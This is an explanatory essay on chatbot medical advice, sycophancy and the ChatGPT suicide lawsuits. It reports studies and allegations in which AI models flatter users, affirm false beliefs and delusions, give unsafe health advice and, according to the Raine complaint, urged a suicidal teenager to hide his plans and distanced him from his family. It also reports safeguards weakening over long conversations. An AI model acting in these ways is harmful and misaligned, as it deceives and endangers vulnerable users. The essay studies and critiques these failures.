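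The physicians did not know which chatbot had written which answer. They called an answer "problematic" if it fell below what a qualified specialist would write, and "unsafe" if acting on it could harm the patient. The share of problematic answers was 21.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 27.5 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5 percent for GPT-4o and 43.2 percent for Llama (almost all from version 3.1). The share of unsafe answers was 5.0 percent for Claude, 13.1 percent for Llama and 13.5 percent for GPT-4o.

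The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient. The chatbots almost always answered immediately, and sometimes the advice happened to suit the patient. When it didn't, the results resembled the Tessa case. Several answers recommended giving a child water, which is sensible for a six-year-old but can kill a young infant. One recommended foods rich in potassium to lower blood pressure, which can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. All four chatbots gave a problematic answer about bleeding in pregnancy, where the right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is. Llama repeated Tessa's mistake by recommending a large cut in daily calories without any information about the person.

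Draelos and colleagues estimate that even a 5 percent rate would mean more than two million unsafe answers a month in the United States. That estimate is uncertain. It depends on real questions resembling the ones in the study, but the researchers deliberately chose requests for advice, where the danger is greatest, and left out requests for general information. Only one physician judged each answer, and "unsafe" meant that the answer could cause harm, not that it had. The researchers also believe that doctors give unsafe answers far less than 5 percent of the time, which is plausible for a doctor who has the patient's records, but the study didn't measure this.

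The rates are also out of date, since every model in the study has newer successors. Draelos and colleagues say the proportion of unsafe answers has probably changed. More recent work suggests that the underlying weakness at least partly lasted into 2026. A study published in April by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that leading models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible causes of a patient's symptoms (summarised in HealthDay, 2026). That list matters most at the start of a consultation, when the doctor still knows little and has to decide what to ask.

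### How an AI can outperform doctors and still give bad advice

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that seems to suggest the opposite. Its system, MAI-DxO, found the correct diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

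*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the test works. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model holds the complete case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors with different jobs, such as ranking the possible diagnoses, choosing tests and arguing against the leading diagnosis.

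In one case, a hospital patient had become ill from something swallowed on the ward. OpenAI's o3, an ordinary model, treated antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis. The estimated cost was $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient directly about the substance, the patient admitted swallowing it, and the system made the correct diagnosis for $795.

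Better models can't fully explain the contrast with Draelos and colleagues. Nori and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without the five doctors, and it solved 49.3 percent of the difficult cases, well above the physicians' score. The same model gave the most unsafe answers in the Draelos study, though the exact versions may have differed. The important difference seems to be the task. In Microsoft's test, GPT-4o had instructions to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis, and it received accurate results. Draelos and colleagues gave it a single sentence from a member of the public, and it answered straight away.

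The two studies also measure different things. Microsoft counted correct diagnoses and compared them with those of individual generalists, who in practice would refer many such cases to a specialist. Draelos and colleagues counted answers that fell short of a specialist's standard, including those that only left out a warning. A system could identify a rare infection better than most doctors and still fail to ask a parent how old the baby is. None of the journal's cases involved a healthy patient, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that was not there.

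Ordinary users may not benefit from a model's knowledge even when they can ask as many questions as they like. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now older models. The researchers concluded that people were better off with online searches or their own judgement.

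MAI-DxO's success suggests that chatbots should ask more questions before they give medical advice, which would probably prevent most of the danger for the parent with a feverish baby. The result is less reassuring about eating disorders, because the simulated patient in Microsoft's test answers every question accurately from a case file, while a real patient may hide symptoms. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where real patients will talk to the system and physicians will assess them independently. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that the study will take place in emergency department waiting rooms. Some of these patients will presumably leave out things that matter.

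## The warmth experiment: kinder models make more errors

Many of the unsafe medical answers that Draelos and colleagues found came from chatbots with too little information about the patient, but a chatbot's manner can also cause errors. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound kinder, and all five then made more factual mistakes. The increase was larger when users said they were sad.

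### Training models to sound kinder

The researchers started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated, containing 3,667 replies. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o itself, Mistral-Small, Qwen and two sizes of Llama. Human raters confirmed that the new models sounded warmer than the originals.

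Each model answered the same questions before and after this training. There were 500 questions each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent wrong, depending on the task. Error rates then rose by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 in general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points, or about seven more wrong answers in every hundred. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst combinations of model, task and message.)

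In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work, most models correctly answer that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response" to one.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the questions with an added sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, deferred to the model or suggested a wrong answer. The gap between the warm and original models changed as follows.

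| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several statistical analyses, so small differences between them mean little. But sadness clearly widened the gap, while anger and happiness did not. Users' wrong beliefs also misled the original models, though less often. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm model sympathises and tells him he is right.

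### Was warmth really the cause?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers ran several checks. In the most convincing one, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. So fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself make the models much less accurate.

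The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these usual tests would probably have missed the rise in errors. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

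Standing instructions to be warm, without any training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models pick up the human habit of softening the truth to spare a friend's feelings, because kindness and evasion tend to occur together in their training text. Human raters may add to the effect by preferring a kind answer to a correct one.

It is not entirely clear what the training taught the models. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten replies with the originals, so other rewrites may have become less accurate as well as less formal. The cold and warm replies may also differ in ways other than warmth.

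The result's importance in everyday use is less clear. All five models date from 2024, and large companies use more elaborate training. The test questions had clear answers, unlike most questions about a marriage or a bereavement. If people rarely say they are sad when they ask a factual question, the experiment overstates the risk.

The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warmer makes it less accurate. They propose training that rewards warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of honest but kind disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. They leave open whether either would work.

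### OpenAI withdraws an agreeable model

A year before the Oxford paper appeared, a similar problem affected ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to the product's GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and it began restoring the previous version on Monday.

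The problem came from how OpenAI scored replies during fine-tuning. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Suppose a man is furious with his sister, writes a letter breaking off contact and asks ChatGPT for its opinion. If the reply praises his courage, he may press thumbs-up within seconds. If he regrets the letter a month later, he has no button to record that. OpenAI described this problem in general terms in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

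Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reaction. It later promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a release, even when the measurements look good.

The two cases have similar results but different causes. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to use a warmer tone, and the models agreed with users more as a side effect. OpenAI trained its model partly on user approval, which rewards agreement more directly. A company that wants its users to be happy can therefore build a sycophantic model without intending to.

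### How agreement can feed a delusion

A wrong answer about the shape of the Earth does little harm. Agreement is more dangerous when a person returns to the same frightening idea for hours or weeks. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe how this could produce a feedback loop. (*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.)

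Suppose a woman's colleagues go to lunch without her, and she asks a chatbot whether they are excluding her on purpose. A model trained to please users will tend to treat her suspicion as reasonable and suggest reasons for it. Like most people, she gives more weight to evidence that fits what she already suspects, so she writes back with more confidence and mentions other slights. The app then sends the model the whole conversation, which now contains much more about deliberate exclusion, and the model's reply continues in the same direction. If she stops seeing friends who might disagree, nothing interrupts this cycle.

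A little arithmetic shows how fast belief can grow. Suppose she starts by giving the plot a 10 percent chance, which means odds of 1 to 9. She assumes that the chatbot is three times as likely to agree if she is right as if she is wrong. Each agreement then multiplies the odds by three:

- after one agreement, the odds are 3 to 9, or 25 percent;
- after two, they are 9 to 9, or 50 percent;
- after three, they are 27 to 9, or 75 percent.

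She calculated correctly from a wrong assumption. If the chatbot agrees with everybody, it is just as likely to agree when she is wrong, so each agreement should multiply the odds by one and leave her belief at 10 percent. Even if the chatbot sometimes disagreed, she would be wrong to count its three replies as separate pieces of evidence, because the second and third partly repeat the first.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether careful reasoning is enough to protect users from a sycophantic chatbot, using a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user. She starts undecided between a true and a false belief. In each round she states an opinion, usually the one she finds more likely. The chatbot then reports a fact, and she updates her belief by the rules of probability. An impartial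 chatbot picks the fact at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, inventing it if necessary.

In this model, each fact favors one belief over the other by only 1.5 to 1. A user who trusts the chatbot needs to hear twelve more misleading facts than accurate ones to become 99 percent sure of the false belief. This happens in fewer than 1 percent of conversations with an impartial chatbot, but in about half of those with a chatbot that is sycophantic in every reply. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raises the rate significantly.

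Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to stop the chatbot from inventing facts. This helped, but a chatbot can still mislead by choosing which facts to mention. If a user is worried about vaccines, it can mention the child who had a severe allergic reaction and leave out the large study that found no danger. The second was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. This also helped considerably, but some users still became deluded when between 10 and 50 percent of replies were sycophantic. Above that range, the flattery was so obvious that users learned to ignore it. In this model, reducing sycophancy from 80 to 40 percent could therefore make a user who had been warned worse off.

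We shouldn't read these rates as predictions about people. The imaginary user has no other source of information, such as friends or newspapers, and she discusses one question for 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues argue that if a perfect reasoner is vulnerable, ordinary people probably are too. That seems plausible for someone who relies only on a chatbot, but less so for someone who asks someone else or loses interest. The model does show that a user can spiral without being foolish, and that warnings and fact-checking may not be enough if the chatbot is still sycophantic.

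### Tests with simulated users

Deliberately exposing people with psychosis to a sycophantic chatbot would be unethical, so researchers use simulated users to test for delusion reinforcement, which means responses that confirm or extend a user's fixed, false beliefs.

Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 short conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a suspicious employee and another played the chatbot. A third copy rated each message for paranoia. The rating of each side's message predicted the rating of the other's next message, as the feedback loop implies. But because the researchers had told the simulated users how suspicious to be and the chatbots what style to respond in, the result shows only that the loop can occur and doesn't establish how often it does.

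*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) compared eight commercial and open models. A clinician wrote 16 scenarios of 12 messages each, in which the user moves from ordinary loneliness or curiosity to a delusion and then to a dangerous plan. Another model scored the replies from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for endorsing or elaborating on it. The average was 0.91, close to the score of 1 for going along with the delusion without confirming or denying it. The models suggested outside help in only 37 percent of the replies where it was appropriate, and never did so in 51 of the 128 conversations.

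Results varied widely, from 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Taken together, the models did worse when the user hinted at the delusion or the plan instead of stating it. This is worrying because someone ashamed of an idea or afraid of being stopped may well only hint at it.

These scenarios had no comparison group, so the models might simply have been bad at handling distress. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Lost in Delusion* by running matched pairs of conversations that expressed the same distress, with a delusion in only one of them. They based 30 invented people on features of 40 reported cases and had a language model play them. Over 16 turns, each person went from small talk to thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. The study produced 4,200 conversations with six models.

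When a delusion was present, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 went along with it in fewer than 5 percent of replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 percent, and three smaller open models in between 53 and 61 percent. The weaker models could still recognise distress, and when asked to rate it, they gave similar scores with and without the delusion. But in the most dangerous phase, one of them, OLMo-3-7B, suggested outside help at least once in 66 percent of conversations without a delusion and in only 22 percent of those with one.

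The most useful finding distinguishes comforting a person from accepting their belief. In delusional conversations, the longer a model kept accepting the user's premise, the less likely it was to suggest help. In ordinary distress, a model that kept accepting the premise was slightly more likely to suggest help. Validating the user's feelings was also associated with fewer suggestions of help, but equally in both kinds of conversation, so it does not explain why delusions are especially dangerous.

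Clinicians already make this distinction. The man from the first section who wrongly believes that his neighbours are spying on him needs comfort as much as anyone. A good reply might acknowledge that he is frightened and exhausted, ask how he has been sleeping and suggest that he call his doctor, all without agreeing that anyone is spying. (The study covered beliefs about a conscious AI, a spiritual mission and romantic or emotional dependence on a chatbot, but not persecution, so his case remains untested there.)

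GPT-5.5 gave replies of this kind in the examples that Aquilina and colleagues examined. It was also less dismissive of users' emotions than Claude Haiku 4.5, although human raters often disagreed about what counts as dismissive. This is some evidence that a model can be kind without the loss of accuracy that Ibrahim and colleagues found, as is Anthropic's report that it halved sycophancy in conversations about relationships. But neither study measured both warmth and factual accuracy before and after training, which a direct test would require.

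Better instructions only partly helped the weaker models. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying made it less likely to assist with harmful plans, but this benefit disappeared when the user was delusional. Telling it to check for delusions and then recommend a suitable response reduced agreement with delusions. However, OLMo-3-7B missed 80 percent of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62 percent of messages from people who were only distressed. Such a false flag could lead a chatbot to treat a grieving widow as psychotic because she says she still talks to her husband.

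### An audit of 810 conversations

Agreement can also feed symptoms other than delusions. On 7 August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published an audit of nine chatbots that also covered depression, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. The details and figures below come from an earlier version, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, by Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026).

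The researchers combined these five vulnerabilities with six things a user might want, such as agreement, reassurance or permission to do something risky, to create 30 types of user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each type in three conversations with each chatbot. Most of the 810 conversations lasted about eight turns. A separate model scored every reply for 13 kinds of risk.

Whether a kind reply such as reassurance helps depends on context. Most people who worry about having touched something dirty feel better when someone tells them they are fine. A person with OCD also feels better, but only briefly, and the relief reinforces the habit of asking, which helps maintain the illness. Weilnhammer and colleagues call such patterns "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops".

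Overall, though, concerning replies were least common with OCD and most common with psychosis and mania. They became more frequent as conversations went on, especially for those two conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk and Grok 4 the highest, and newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok. The result for Claude deserves some caution because the same model played the users. Scores from two judging models made by different companies agreed closely, but that doesn't rule out Claude having an advantage when talking to a copy of itself.

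The researchers warn that reducing one kind of harm could increase another, as when a chatbot that stops reassuring people becomes cold or judgemental. Their data support this only weakly. A single factor, ranging from good therapeutic quality to generally concerning behaviour, accounted for 62 percent of the variation in risk, and the next accounted for less than 9 percent. Most risks therefore rose and fell together, which suggests that a generally better model would reduce many of them at once.

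Long conversations do not always become more dangerous. 404 Media describes another test with a simulated delusional user, in which the safer models grew more cautious as the chat went on. The University of Oxford's summary of the published audit reports that replacing one concerning reply early in a conversation made later exchanges safer. If so, a safeguard that catches the first bad replies may not need to catch every later one.

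We cannot tell from these audits how often real users receive such replies, because the researchers designed the simulated users to put pressure on the chatbots. The University of Oxford warns against reading the results as estimates of ordinary use. The audits also measure what chatbots write, not whether anyone becomes ill. All the models named here have newer successors.

### What clinicians dispute about "AI psychosis"

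Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised speech. Journalists and researchers use "AI psychosis" for cases in which such symptoms appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that the term has no agreed definition or diagnostic criteria. Their own definition covers any adverse psychological symptoms after intense or prolonged use, so it would include depression. Most reported cases involve delusions, sometimes without other signs of psychosis. A study using the broad definition would find many more cases than one requiring a diagnosis.

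The dispute over cause is harder to settle. Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that chatbots have encouraged psychosis and self-harm. Dohnány and colleagues are more cautious. Two of them have seen patients in UK clinics who used chatbots extensively while psychosis or mania was emerging, but the group says causes are hard to infer from individual reports. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps little and has a lot to say, so long conversations at night may be an early symptom of the illness. Isolated people also use chatbots more, and isolation is more common among people with psychiatric diagnoses.

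Chandra and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report about an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe, after weeks of talking to a chatbot, that he was trapped in a false universe. He reportedly cut ties with his family on its advice. He was also taking ketamine, which can distort perception, and reportedly took more of it on the chatbot's advice. The drug, the conversations or both together could have caused the episode. A transcript can show that a chatbot endorsed a delusion, but not whether the delusion would have developed without the chatbot.

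To me the most reasonable position would be premature certainty in neither direction:

 a chatbot can probably strengthen a delusion that has already begun, while the evidence that it can make a healthy person psychotic is still thin.

Nobody knows how common these cases are. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a review that found 17 possible cases in the media, none clinically validated. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 collected by the Human Line Project, along with press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show possible signs of psychosis, though signs in messages aren't enough to diagnose it.

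Case counts mean little unless we know how many people would have become ill anyway. Dohnány and colleagues report that about 3 percent of people experience psychosis at some point in their lives. If ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 were typical, about 15 million of them have had or will have psychosis, whether or not chatbots contribute. Thousands could therefore fall ill by coincidence while using ChatGPT. But with so many vulnerable users, even a small additional risk could harm a great many people.

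A study that followed a large group of users over time, recording how they used chatbots and who became ill, would give a better answer than collecting more stories. *Technological folie à deux* also proposes a central system for reporting suspected cases, like the UK's system for side effects of medicines. It could reveal new kinds of harm quickly, though not how often they occur. In the meantime, the paper suggests that clinicians ask patients whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people questioned. The answer can help with treatment even if the cause of the illness is unknown.

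## The ChatGPT suicide lawsuits and the defence of misuse

Courts now face the question of causation that also divides clinicians. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and argues that he misused it. Many similar suits have followed *Raine v. OpenAI*, but no court has yet decided whether the company is liable.

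### How a homework tool became a confidant

The parents' account comes from Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. It gives only their side, so what follows is allegation, although the lawyers quote extensively from Adam's chat logs.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and anxious, but felt nothing about the recent deaths of his dog and his grandmother. ChatGPT replied that numbness after a loss can be the brain's way of protecting itself, and offered to help him think of ways to remember them. A counsellor might have said much the same. The parents object that ChatGPT kept him talking and did not suggest that he see one.

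He soon began to write about suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods from January 2025, and that it also drew him away from his family. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother knew only the side he chose to show, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. When he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep them hidden. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. He died on 11 April. If this account is accurate, his use of ChatGPT was emotional reliance, meaning dependence on a chatbot for comfort that displaces other people, activities or care.

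### The design that the parents blame

The parents argue that OpenAI built GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to create this dependence. They point to its memory, which was on by default and stored details of his beliefs and personality, allegedly helping ChatGPT seem to understand him better than any person could. They also point to its expressions of empathy, its sycophancy and its availability at any hour. Most of the features they cite also make a chatbot comforting.

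They also blame changes in OpenAI's written rules for the model. In 2022, the rules required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI adopted rules under which ChatGPT should let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that relaxing the safeguards was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

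The changes are documented, but OpenAI's motive for them is disputed. The 2022 rule covered content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, which doesn't obviously include every message from someone who feels suicidal. The later rules still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. There is also a clinical argument for continuing the conversation, which is why the Therabot team did so. A jury could accept that ChatGPT was right to keep talking and still find that what it said broke OpenAI's rules.

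OpenAI's testing may be harder to defend. On the day the Raines sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where parts of the safety training "may degrade". According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests, but 73.5 percent when OpenAI later tested it on conversations with several turns. People in distress often send more than one message, which the single-message tests did not cover. The parents also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch before Google did.

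The lawyers say that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, yet the software never ended a conversation.

The parents are suing for strict product liability and negligence, over both ChatGPT's design and a failure to warn, as well as for wrongful death and unfair business practices. Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. Negligence means breaching a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. TIME reports that the parents' lawyers will have to prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. That standard applies to their most serious accusation, deliberate wrongdoing, but ordinary negligence usually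 requires less.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in court on 25 November 2025. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's statement that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. He had also written that people in his life ignored his repeated requests for help.

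ChatGPT could have referred Adam to help 100 times and also done everything his parents allege, because a hotline number in one reply doesn't undo harmful information in the next. The referrals also come to about one for every four of the 377 flagged messages, if each referral followed a flagged message. The two counts come from opposing sides, however, and may not be directly comparable.

OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats that need more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December, it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

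In the same court filing, OpenAI argues that, to the extent that anything "caused" Adam's death, it was at least partly his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by Futurism. The company says he broke its terms of service, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and evaded its safeguards. Edelson answered that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

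### Misuser, foreseeable user or patient?

A person who asks a chatbot for help with suicide does misuse it, even though the victim is the user. This doesn't settle who is liable, because American product law generally requires makers to guard against misuse they could reasonably foresee. A carmaker, for example, has to expect crashes by drivers who speed illegally. This requirement is presumably why OpenAI's list includes "unforeseeable use".

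Treating the person purely as a misuser would put most of the responsibility on them. The provider would prohibit harmful requests, refuse them and perhaps close the accounts of people who persist. These measures make much more sense against a fraudster than for someone in crisis, who is unlikely to be deterred by terms of service and may lose a source of support along with the account. Calling someone a misuser also assumes a settled intention, but suicidal people are often ambivalent. According to his parents, Adam asked for harmful information and also hoped that someone would stop him. OpenAI itself says he had repeatedly asked people for help, which fits poorly with the idea of a determined misuser.

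OpenAI could hardly argue that such users are unforeseeable. It had written rules for conversations about suicide and built software to detect them. Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and later died by suicide. If a person in crisis is a foreseeable user, the provider has to design for them. For example, it should test its safeguards in long conversations and make sure they still work when a user gives a misleading reason for a request. It would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, but not for every death.

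Calling the person a patient would require much more. A therapist has to assess the danger, follow up and sometimes break confidentiality. Therabot's staff did something similar when they phoned participants after an alert. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. Phoning one in 10,000 of them would mean more than 90,000 calls a week, and staff would need to know who each person was. A company facing a therapist's liability might well prefer to refuse emotional conversations altogether. That would also end the modest relief from depression that Kuta and colleagues found among people who talked to ordinary ChatGPT.

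"Foreseeable user" seems the best description of someone using a general-purpose chatbot, although there would be a stronger reason to treat users of a product sold as therapy as patients. This description also leaves some room for the defence of misuse. If a user has to work hard to defeat a well-tested safeguard, the company can better argue that it took reasonable care, and a jury may assign part of the fault to the user. The argument is weak if the safeguard fails after a long conversation or a simple excuse. Applied this way, the defence would give companies a reason to build safeguards that hold up, which they would not have if a clause in the terms of service were enough.

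### The lawsuits of 2026

In early 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined twelve cases, including the Raines', under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a trial judge was assigned. Some plaintiffs are bereaved relatives, while others say that ChatGPT harmed them directly. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases by 1 December.

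OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement on these cases because first filings often leave out important circumstances. In a Florida case over a mass shooting, it argues instead that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The more closely a company monitors conversations, the harder it is to claim that it could not have known. This could discourage monitoring, unless courts also ask what a careful company would have noticed.

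State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. These eight states coordinated their cases and share lawyers, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), which also counts five new private suits that week. The states rely on consumer-protection law, which prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Iowa's allegation that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and appears compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it.

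OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. It also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. This is reassuring about the typical teenager but is little evidence about the few at greatest risk. If one teenager in 100 spent four hours a day on it and the rest spent 12 minutes, the average would still be about 14 minutes.

Two days after the states sued, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three of the private suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, according to his family's lawyers. They allege that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The plaintiffs in the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic and that they are now recovering. The claims include product liability,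 negligence, invasion of privacy and deliberately encouraging suicide.

Other plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment. In July, a Florida pastor alleged that ChatGPT's health advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). On 27 October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

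The licensing argument could make chatbots less safe. Draelos and colleagues found that chatbots often gave unsafe answers because they failed to ask about the patient. But asking about someone's age, symptoms and medicines makes a chatbot's answer more like the practice of medicine. If courts punished individual advice but tolerated general information, companies might train chatbots to ask even fewer questions.

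The three kinds of lawsuit require different proof, roughly as follows.

| Legal theory | Main cases | What the plaintiffs mainly have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability and negligence | Raine, Habib and the other coordinated cases | A defect or a lack of care contributed to the injury |
| Consumer protection | Florida and the eight states | OpenAI deceived consumers or treated them unfairly |
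| Unlicensed practice of medicine | The Florida pastor, the woman with epilepsy | The advice amounted to medical practice and led to harm |

Courts have issued few rulings so far. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's summary of court records, as of 25 October no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, and none had ruled on the state suits. In the most relevant decision, from a since-settled case against the companion app Character.AI, a federal judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. That distinction will be difficult to apply in *Raine*, because the parents object both to memory and missing age checks, which are product features, and to what ChatGPT wrote.

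In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. The procedural ruling allowed the case to continue alongside the state proceedings, without deciding whether ChatGPT was to blame.

### What a lawsuit can show about cause

A lawsuit can produce evidence that researchers rarely see. Each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, so a trial could reveal complete transcripts, internal test results and what OpenAI's staff knew. In *Raine*, the transcripts should show whether ChatGPT discouraged Adam from talking to his family, and what it wrote before and after each referral.

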